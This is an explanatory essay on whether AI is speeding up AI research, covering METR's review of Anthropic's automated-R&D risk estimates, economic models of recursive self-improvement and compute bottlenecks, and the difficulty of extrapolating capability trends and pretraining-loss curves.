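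METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's reasoning on this subject. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the evidence inadequate. It considered the report's staff survey too small and too coarse to reveal much, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but partly because of its own tests of the model.

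METR also criticized the February report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration well before AI could do all the research. The November findings describe this situation, with progress about twice as fast even though AI still can't handle the most important parts of training on its own.

Anthropic did consider partial acceleration in its next risk report, in August. In the public version, it wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate slightly below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it still found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

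The estimate is too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

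In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the redacted evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

The answer depends partly on how one interprets the policy. METR's central guesses are that AI alone would raise the pace to about 1.8 times the earlier rate, and that other factors would supply the rest. That is enough if AI only has to be the main cause of the doubling, but not if it has to account for all of it. The answer also depends on the baseline. METR says Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, a faster earlier period would be the right comparison, and the multiple would be smaller.

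Anthropic has conflicting interests in this estimate. It is selling shares, so it benefits if investors believe that its models help it to improve faster than its competitors. But its own policy treats a doubling as a warning, which gives it a reason to put the estimate just below 2. These interests don't show that anyone at Anthropic skewed the figures, but they are reasons to want an outside assessor whose evidence is public. People who read only the public version of the August report couldn't have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed a factor of 2.

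## Would AI-driven research progress sustain itself?

If AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, that pace might keep rising, hold steady or fall back. I. J. Good expected machines that design better machines to set off an intelligence explosion. But improvements usually get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the outcome depends on whether better AI speeds up research enough to make up for that.

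Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would show self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that it would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of chips and every other outside input stayed fixed. A company that triples its chips every year could progress very quickly for years without meeting this demanding standard.

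### A simple model of the loop

Let A stand for software efficiency. If A doubles, a company needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability. Cunningham and colleagues note that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 in seven years.

Companies raise A through research effort, R, which combines labour, L, with compute for experiments, E:

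R = L^w · E^(1 − w).

The weight w measures how much labour matters. If w is 1/2, then R is the square root of L × E, so a company that keeps its compute fixed needs four times the labour to double its research effort.

The return to research effort, r, describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. It is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R while A is growing steadily. To maintain that growth, effort must rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time A doubles. If r is 1, effort must double with every doubling of A, and if r is 2, it must double only once for every two doublings.

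Now suppose AI does all the research labour, and each doubling of A multiplies that labour by 2^s. If compute stays fixed, research effort grows by a factor of 2^(w·s). Each doubling then pays for the next, with something left over, if

2^(w·s) > 2^(1/r), which is the same as r · w · s > 1.

If the product is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows one case where the product is above 1 and one where it is below 1. In both, the first doubling takes 12 months, r is 1 and w is 1/2.

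| | Fading loop | Accelerating loop |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of each doubling on AI labour | 2 times as much (s = 1) | 8 times as much (s = 3) |
| Effect on research effort | 1.41 times as much | 2.83 times as much |
| Effort the next doubling needs | 2 times as much | 2 times as much |
| r · w · s | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Months for the first four doublings | 12, 17, 24, 34 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Better software might let the company run twice as many copies of the same AI researcher in the fading loop, while in the accelerating loop it also makes each copy a better researcher. The doubling times in the accelerating loop never add up to more than 41 months, so the formula predicts infinite efficiency after about three and a half years. This could not happen in reality, because every training run needs some compute, but a company might get through many doublings before progress stopped.

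Both companies in the table have fully automated their research labour, but only one accelerates. Full automation is therefore not enough for an explosion, and Cunningham and colleagues criticise Good for assuming it is.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

In a rough calculation from published estimates, Cunningham and colleagues take r to be 1 because software efficiency and research effort have both about tripled every year. They also estimate that doubling A raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index by about 4.5 points. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if those 4.5 points double research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so for the loop to sustain itself, switching to Opus 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

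The actual figure seems to have been lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any uplift from AI. If uplift then rose from 1 (no speedup) to 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in the spring of 2026, each point raised it by about 9%. In the simple model, a doubling of A would then raise research effort only about 1.5 times, so the next doubling would take a third longer.

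That conclusion depends heavily on r. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and effort still triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, so 9% would exceed it. Two other considerations make self-sustaining progress less likely. The fourfold uplift is probably too high, and it applies to people's work, which is only part of research effort.

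The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and each point may add more for the latest models than it did for earlier ones. Anthropic's informal emoji polls of its staff averaged about 12 in October, three times the March figure. If the index rose by a point a month between those polls, roughly its earlier pace, and the whole tripling counts as research effort, each point added about 17%, which is close to the threshold. If labour has a weight of only one half, each point added about 8%. The polls are weak evidence, but the gap between these two estimates shows how much the result depends on the weight of labour.

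Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR described the calculation in a METR (2026) note as a very loose first draft. The paper finds that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of Forethought, a research organisation, are more optimistic. They put the chance that software progress would keep accelerating, at least for a while, at about 60%. Their central estimate of the return to software research is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They adjusted it for limited compute and for AI becoming smarter, so it is closer to the product r · w · s than to r alone. They also consider a world where AI has already automated AI research, while Cunningham and colleagues look at 2025 and 2026, when people still did much of it. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now but become strong enough once AI has automated the research.

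Both estimates rely on the past relationship between research effort and progress. In another Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which favours acceleration. But they measure effort by the number of human researchers. Compute for experiments also grew quickly over the same years, and if it caused much of the progress, extra AI labour alone will achieve less than their comparison suggests.

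### How much faster must researchers work to double progress?

Cotra's November 2026 calculation applies the same reasoning in reverse. Cotra starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled and works out how much AI must be helping the company's researchers.

Overall progress comes from better software and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. To double the total from two units to four while compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three, so it must improve three times as fast. If software used to contribute two units for every one from compute, doubling the total means software has to go from two to five, or 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

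Labour is also only one of the inputs to better software. If labour and experiment compute have equal weights, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the speedup. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much effective labour, which is Cotra's range. Different weights would change this range a great deal.

| Weight of labour | Labour needed for software to improve twice as fast | Labour needed for three times as fast |
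|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |
| 1/2 (Cotra) | 4 times | 9 times |
| 1/3 | 8 times | 27 times |

Cotra then accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, while Anthropic keeps hiring at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months of faster progress, the necessary uplift would be perhaps 10, but says that much more or much less is plausible.

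This last step is the least certain. In the simple model, suppose that r is 1 and that A normally triples in a year. Six months at twice the usual pace would leave A about 1.7 times as high as otherwise. Further progress would then take 1.7 times as much effort, which requires three times as much labour, so the uplift needed to sustain that pace would rise from fourfold to twelvefold. After six months at three times the usual pace, the uplift needed would rise from ninefold to 81-fold, far more than even Anthropic's staff report. An uplift of 10 therefore makes sense only if software progress is less than three times its usual pace, if the speedup is very recent, or if ideas get harder to find more slowly than the model assumes.

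Cotra notes that 10 is close to the 12 in the staff polls. The agreement is encouraging, but both numbers are very uncertain. If software and compute used to contribute equally, and we ignore the effect of ideas getting harder to find, an uplift of 10 makes overall progress about 2.1 times as fast as before. An uplift of 2.5 gives about 1.3 times, which is at the bottom of the range that METR considered plausible. People who doubt that researchers are ten times as productive can still accept some acceleration, though probably not a doubling.

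It also matters whether AI speeds researchers up or acts more like extra staff. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched it by hiring any number of people. Ten people working at once duplicate some of each other's work and wait for each other's results. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this by raising research output to a power λ. If λ is 0.7, doubling research output speeds up progress by only about 1.6 times. A researcher with ten AI agents may be more like the head of a team of ten than like someone who thinks ten times as fast, in which case her uplift is well below tenfold.

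### Can more thinking replace experiments?

In the formula for R, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. This might be wrong, because a thousand brilliant researchers sharing one computer would spend most of their time waiting for it.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough extra labour can make up for fixed compute. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and fixed compute caps research effort. For example, with equal weights and a σ of 0.5, four times the labour raises research effort 1.6 times, ten times the labour raises it 1.8 times, and no amount of labour could more than double it. The simple formula is the case where σ is 1.

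*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the main attempt to estimate σ. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute. A company that responds by buying much more compute per employee is treating the two as substitutes.

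Whitfill and Wu got opposite results from two ways of measuring the compute input. When they used raw compute, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) was 2.58, so the two looked like strong substitutes. But a researcher who wants to know whether an idea works in the largest models may have to test it on a model nearly that large, and these have become much more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu instead used the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

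Whitfill and Wu find that a software-only explosion is possible if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the explosion happens only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers and no help from AI, a condition they consider fairly implausible.

The data can't settle which answer is right, because there are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess at several of the inputs. They assumed that every company spent a third as much compute on research as on training, in every year. This is a particular problem for the second estimate, which controls for training compute. The assumption implies that the number of large experiments never changed, so only the changes in staff numbers are left to explain. Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development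 compute in 2024 went on experiments and other work outside the final training runs. That is about nine times the compute used for the final training runs, rather than a third, though the two sources may define training differently.

METR's assessment provides some indirect evidence about σ. If labour and experiments were perfect complements, AI that helped only with labour couldn't have sped up progress. A large speedup from AI therefore counts against a σ near zero, unless experiment compute also began growing faster or AI made experiments more efficient. It doesn't rule out a σ of 0.5, since weaker complementarity might matter only once uplift is much higher.

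Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint on faster progress. One said that experiments were already waiting for compute, so abundant labour wouldn't speed things up enormously.

The usual reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose more promising ideas, design tests that rule out several explanations at once, and learn from small models instead of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, a company can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an intelligence explosion. AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments, and nobody has measured whether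 it does.

Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, but this helps less than it seems to, because the same software also lets the company train a more capable model with the chips it has. If researchers need to test ideas on something close to that model, they can still run only as many tests as before.

### Chips

Fixed hardware limits how many experiments a company can run, how many AI researchers it can run, and how quickly it can train new models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. Once that share passes 1%, it can't grow another hundredfold, and further growth in AI labour has to come from more chips or from agents that do more with each chip.

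Some software improvements may also need larger training runs to be useful. Cunningham and colleagues discuss an estimate by Hans Gundlach and co-authors that better methods improved efficiency by 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5 times for small ones. To illustrate the risk, Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula in which capability equals training compute, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the level of software, A. If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 until the company gets more chips.

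They also suggest why this may be too pessimistic. Companies may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected their training runs to grow. If chips became scarce, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that don't need large runs. The past record can't show how well that search would go.

The world's AI computing capacity has been doubling about every seven months, and better models bring in revenue that pays for more computing capacity. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop adds to the software loop, so the two together could be self-sustaining even if neither would be on its own. The economic loop is slower because it requires building factories, power stations and data centres. Local opposition in the United States led to the cancellation of at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of chips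 therefore seems more likely to limit an acceleration that takes months than one that takes several years.

### Data from the world

A model can't learn from data that nobody has collected. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better data, such as better-filtered web pages and large collections of expert work. Some of this progress can happen only once, because a company that has already removed the worst pages from its training text gains nothing by removing them again.

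AI can produce some kinds of data itself, such as checked solutions to programming problems, and it can help design the environments used for reinforcement learning. There is also evidence that better algorithms let models learn more from the same data, which would make a data shortage less serious.

These replies work best for mathematics and software, where a computer can check the result. An AI system testing whether a new sales method keeps customers for a year has to wait a year, however many copies of it are running. Such delays would limit how far the research loop's gains spread to other work, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the loop, because improving training software doesn't require much knowledge of customers.

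### Work that is hard to grade

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. AI could therefore improve faster and faster at tasks with clear scores while improving slowly at management, medicine or anything else where success is hard to measure.

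Research includes work that is hard to grade, such as choosing a direction. If AI speeds up only the parts that a program can check, progress may come in a spurt and then slow down. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that each use 50 units of compute, and AI keeps halving the compute that one of them needs. The total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5 and then to about 56, but it can never fall below 50. The early gains would look like the start of a self-sustaining loop, even though AI could at most halve the total this way.

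The obstacle may shrink as models improve. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, better technology gets more AI research out of each unit of compute and reduces the share of research tasks that only people can do. The second effect is important because research tasks are complements. If people still have to choose every research direction, making coding agents more efficient soon stops helping, but making them better at choosing directions removes the constraint. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it can't show whether such a shortage would then limit the loop.

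Narrow progress might also lead to broad progress. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of an AI system that is optimizing only for benchmark scores and discovers an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and can update its weights while in use. This would be a large second-order improvement and make the gains much less narrow. It is only a possibility, and they still think acceleration in narrow capabilities is more likely in the near term.

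### METR's view of the next year

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that METR saw no strong diminishing returns either, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether METR had good evidence that experiment compute, for example, wasn't a serious constraint, or simply found no clear evidence that it was.

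The statement is consistent with the July note by Whitfill and Cunningham, who considered most of the same obstacles, found no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and concluded that they couldn't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. The statement is also weaker than the claim that the loop sustains itself. Anthropic will probably have more chips and staff in a year, and its models may take over more of the research. Progress could speed up throughout that year even if r · w · s is below 1 and the loop would fade without those extra inputs.

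## Why is past growth in capability hard to extrapolate?

Past growth in AI capability is hard to extrapolate because the same data fit curves with very different continuations, and the data rarely show which curve to extend. Extending the trend is still a natural starting point for a forecaster who can't tell whether the research loop will sustain itself, since several measures of capability have risen fairly steadily for years.

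### Three curves that start out alike

Suppose a measure of capability starts at 1 and doubles every year. Another measure begins at almost the same rate but levels off at 1,000, following the formula

x = 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^(−t)),

where t is the number of years. A third also takes a year over its first doubling, but each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, so the next takes 0.95 years and the one after that about 0.9.

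| Years | Levels off at 1,000 | Doubles every year | Doubling time shrinks by 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 4 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 31 | 32 | 49 |
| 8 | 204 | 256 | 995 |
| 10 | 506 | 1,024 | 11,700 |

After five years the highest reading is only about 1.6 times the lowest, but after ten years it is 23 times the lowest. The shrinking-time curve would reach infinity after 20 years. Real growth could not follow the curve that far, but it might follow it for a decade.

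Measurements of AI are often too imprecise to distinguish curves like these. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12. With errors that large, a single measurement at year five would not help identify the right curve. Even one at year ten might not distinguish 506 from 1,024, although the levelling curve would already be halfway to its ceiling.

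Capabilities indexes have narrower intervals. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 (interval 153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex, released two months later, at 156.2 (interval 153.7 to 159.7). The intervals overlap so much that the later model may not be more capable. Each is at least four points wide, or about three months of progress at the recent pace. Scores this precise can establish a trend over several years, but they can't show that the trend changed last quarter.

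Using many models averages out some of the error, but not errors that the newest models share. For example, if the estimates of how long METR's longest tasks take people are too high, the curve would seem to bend upwards.

The dispute over whether Anthropic's index jumped once or began to rise faster shows how much freedom this leaves. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) accepts METR's case against a jump alone but finds that a jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits the data quite well. A forecaster who accepts this version would expect slower growth from here than the jump suggests.

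One way to choose between curves is to fit each one to some of the data and see how well it predicts the rest, as Epoch AI did. This is good at ruling out complicated curves that fit past points closely only because they are flexible enough to fit anything. But it can't detect a ceiling that no model has come near. In the example above, steady doubling and the levelling curve, each fitted to the first four years of data, would predict the fifth almost equally well.

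The alternative is to have a reason to expect a growth curve of a certain shape. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports an argument that time horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially. A system that has learned to plan and correct its errors over several weeks should be able to do the same over several months, so each doubling should need less new skill than the last. A reader replied that a junior programmer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't therefore ready to direct a large project for years. That seems right, and it shows that longer tasks can require new skills. But someone who has directed a two-year project could probably direct a four-year one, so the argument may still hold for tasks much longer than those models do now.

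### Measures that disagree

Even with perfect measurements, whether progress had sped up would depend on the metric. Epoch AI finds that the growth rate of its capabilities index rose by 90% in April 2024, while the growth rate of METR's time horizon rose by 40% that October. An index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best.

Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML V2 differs because it gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't focused reinforcement learning on working under those restrictions. If so, the acceleration on other measures partly reflects which skills developers chose to train. The index and the time horizon would then confirm each other less than they seem to, since both depend heavily on skills that developers were working on at the time.

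A score on a single benchmark is also hard to extrapolate because it can't exceed 100%. Understanding AI reports that scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, then to 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. The small gains after GPT-4 mostly reflect the limits of the test, since around 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

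The same model can also be on trend or ahead of it, depending on the comparison. Todd notes that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on trend on Epoch's index, while Anthropic's version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months. Todd suspected that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks. A reader pointed out that both charts used the same scores from Anthropic, and that the outside estimates converted them to Epoch's scale to include OpenAI's and Google's models. If so, Mythos Preview was a leap for Anthropic but not for the industry, because Anthropic had been behind.

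### How well do models predict text?

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI published in November 2026, proposes that AI companies compare their models by a very different kind of measure, pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that later stages mostly harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

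Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. Given "I really like", a model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. One does this for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(actual next token).

If a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to the three tokens that occur in a text, its loss is (0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30) / 3, or about 1.03. This number, also called log-perplexity, would be zero for a perfect predictor. MMLU scores have a ceiling, but loss can keep improving until only the truly unpredictable part of the text is left, so one test can cover many generations of models.

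OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability that these models assigned to the correct token therefore rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

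METR then fitted two straight lines to the record. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. Steady growth in compute wouldn't normally cause this, because under the usual scaling laws each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the previous one did.

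| Measure | Start of the faster trend | New rate as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizon, as fitted by Epoch AI | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| WeirdML V2 | No break found | – |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The multiples aren't directly comparable, since a point on an index, a doubling of task length and a fall in loss are different units. The dates are also hard to reconcile. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Anyone extrapolating from loss alone in 2025 would have concluded that OpenAI had stalled, while growth in the index and the time horizon was speeding up.

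The progress that didn't show up in the loss came largely from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capabilities index. In 2026 the pattern reversed, and the loss broke its trend while the two capability indexes that Techkoll mentions didn't.

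In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to measure how much progress loss leaves out. He predicted the index scores of 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, from each model's loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose 6.9 points for each year later a model was released. That is 52% of the rate at which the best open models improved (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%), so a forecaster who knew exactly how loss would change might still miss about half of the progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' private models, which may rely more or less on later training.

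### Is the break in the loss real?

The record has several possible flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. GPT-4o also divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4, and the chart may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, partly because newer models train on more code, which would improve their predictions of OpenAI's code more than their other abilities. Ivanov's open models provide some evidence against this, because the results hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code. Mowshowitz also doubts that the break is an artefact, but doesn't rule it out.

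Even a real break in the trend could be temporary. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for about two years. It then fixed the problem, gw says, and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, in much the same way. On gw's account, OpenAI could then quickly scale up several times with computing power it already had. gw isn't certain that this is what happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

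Mowshowitz's comparison of models fits this account. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later. In between, OpenAI returned to models that predicted text less well. A steady improvement of 0.022 a year over the whole earlier period would total only about 0.08, which is the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. The earlier trend was therefore one large improvement followed by a long gap.

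Forecasts differ greatly depending on which explanation one accepts. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about five months at the rate since February 2026 and about three years at the earlier rate. If the recent fall was catching up, it may be better to use the average rate since GPT-3.5, about 0.05 a year, at which it would take around a year and a half. Even a forecaster who got the timing right would not know what a model with a loss of 0.69 could do. Yudkowsky remarked, in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

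In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining. His criticisms are mainly of Pachocki's proposal to use loss as a limit, under which companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they can adequately understand and monitor their models. Kaplan argues that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead.

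Two of these criticisms also matter for forecasting. One is the omission that Ivanov tried to measure, and the other is that a measure becomes less informative once a company has a reason to manipulate it. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss, because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur, yet it could be arbitrarily capable. If companies adopted limits on loss, the past relationship between loss and capability might stop holding.

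### When the causes of growth change

The growth of METR's time horizons has been the most closely watched trend in AI. METR originally estimated that they doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3 times a year. Its first report said the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but this was based on only six models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay from early 2026, says a January update confirmed the faster pace, which it puts at a doubling about every 3.5 months, or growth of about ten times a year. After two years, a model horizon that starts at 12 hours would reach about three working weeks at the slower pace and about eight working months at the faster one.

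Part of the revision came from changing the test. METR reports that the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days with its old set of tasks and 89 days with the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, so the two sets measure slightly different things. Over two years, a horizon grows about 100-fold if it doubles every 109 days and almost 300-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

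The main dispute is over why the pace increased. A common explanation is that developers began spending much more compute on reinforcement learning. If so, the faster pace can't last, because reinforcement learning's share of compute can't keep rising. Suppose a company's total training compute quadruples every year, and reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it. If the company raises that share to 5% the next year and 25% the year after, compute for reinforcement learning grows twentyfold each year. Raising the share to 50% in the third year gives only eightfold growth. If the share then stays at 50%, compute for reinforcement learning grows only as fast as the total, which is fourfold a year.

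The gains already made wouldn't disappear. By the essay's calculation, two years of fast doublings followed by a return to the old pace would leave models with horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have had, a gain equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. But a forecaster who treated that one-time gain as a permanent change of pace would be wrong by a larger factor every year.

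Reinforcement learning also gives a model little information for the compute it uses. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts an upper bound of about 16 bits on what a model can learn from each token in pretraining. When a program marks an attempt at a long task only as right or wrong, the model learns at most one bit from it, even if the attempt took 10,000 tokens. This inefficiency doesn't by itself show that progress will slow. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same gain, the next tenfold increase in compute would still help as much as the last. Progress would slow if the information per unit of compute kept falling, which could happen as training tasks get longer.

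Ord has also argued that much of the recent gain came from letting models compute for longer on each problem. That couldn't continue indefinitely either, because a model would eventually cost more than the person it replaced. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* disputes this. One reader of the piece proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks doubles faster than the models' time horizons. Costs should rise somewhat in any case, since a 12-hour task takes more work than a one-hour task, so they would point to an unsustainable trend only if they rose faster than task length.

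Some readers of *METR Time Horizons* thought that a slowdown had already begun. They pointed to the 80% success horizon, which rose quickly up to OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, and then seemed to return to its earlier slope, with Opus 4.6 close to the line. The 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. The two horizons had previously risen together, so noise may have inflated the recent 50% figures, as some METR staff suspected. The same models' results on the same tasks could therefore support a forecast of either continued rapid growth or the start of a slowdown.

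Almost any sudden gain raises similar questions. Todd lists four explanations for Mythos Preview's performance. First, it might have been a fluke or Anthropic catching up. Second, Anthropic might have made an unusually large increase in training compute, which would bring forward gains that other models would have made later. Third, models might be learning general skills that make longer tasks progressively easier. Fourth, AI might already have been speeding up Anthropic's research. Growth should stay fast under the last two explanations and slow again under the first two. Todd favoured the first two in the spring, but METR later found that Anthropic's unreleased models continued the steeper trend, which makes them less convincing as a full explanation.

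Progress in pretraining also has causes that may change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public training recipe and the best public data from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes and model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 1.9 times a year. If data stopped improving and the other improvements continued, it would rise only about 1.2 times a year. Extrapolating total efficiency would miss this possible slowdown, because the total doesn't show how much of the growth came from data. The study used small models and easy tests, so the proportions could be different for the largest models.

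AI's contribution to research could instead speed growth up. Nearly all the data behind these trends come from years when people did the research, so they can't show how strongly AI feeds back into progress. Suppose AI makes research 1% faster in one year, and this figure doubles annually. After three years the effect is 8%, which is too small to notice in measurements as noisy as METR's. After six years it is 64%, which a line fitted to the first three years would not predict. dprkay adds that there should be a fairly long delay between when a better model arrives and when it affects later ones, which would keep the feedback hidden for longer.

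### Retired tests and unreleased models

The points on a chart are also not a random sample of tests or models. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, written for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years. Companies then stop reporting them, as they did with MMLU, and researchers write harder ones. A benchmark therefore gets most attention while its scores are rising fast. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 100% in nine months, but they started so low because its designers had chosen games that models of the time couldn't play. The speed of such a rise is a poor guide to how fast AI improves at work that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

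METR measures only some models. It says its capacity is limited, so it may take some time to test a new model or may skip it entirely. This would bias the trend if METR were more likely to skip disappointing models. Charts of the best score to date leave out even more models, because they include only those that set a record. These charts follow whichever company is ahead, which nostalgebraist notes was first OpenAI and later Anthropic, so a steady trend for the industry can hide large changes in each company's pace.

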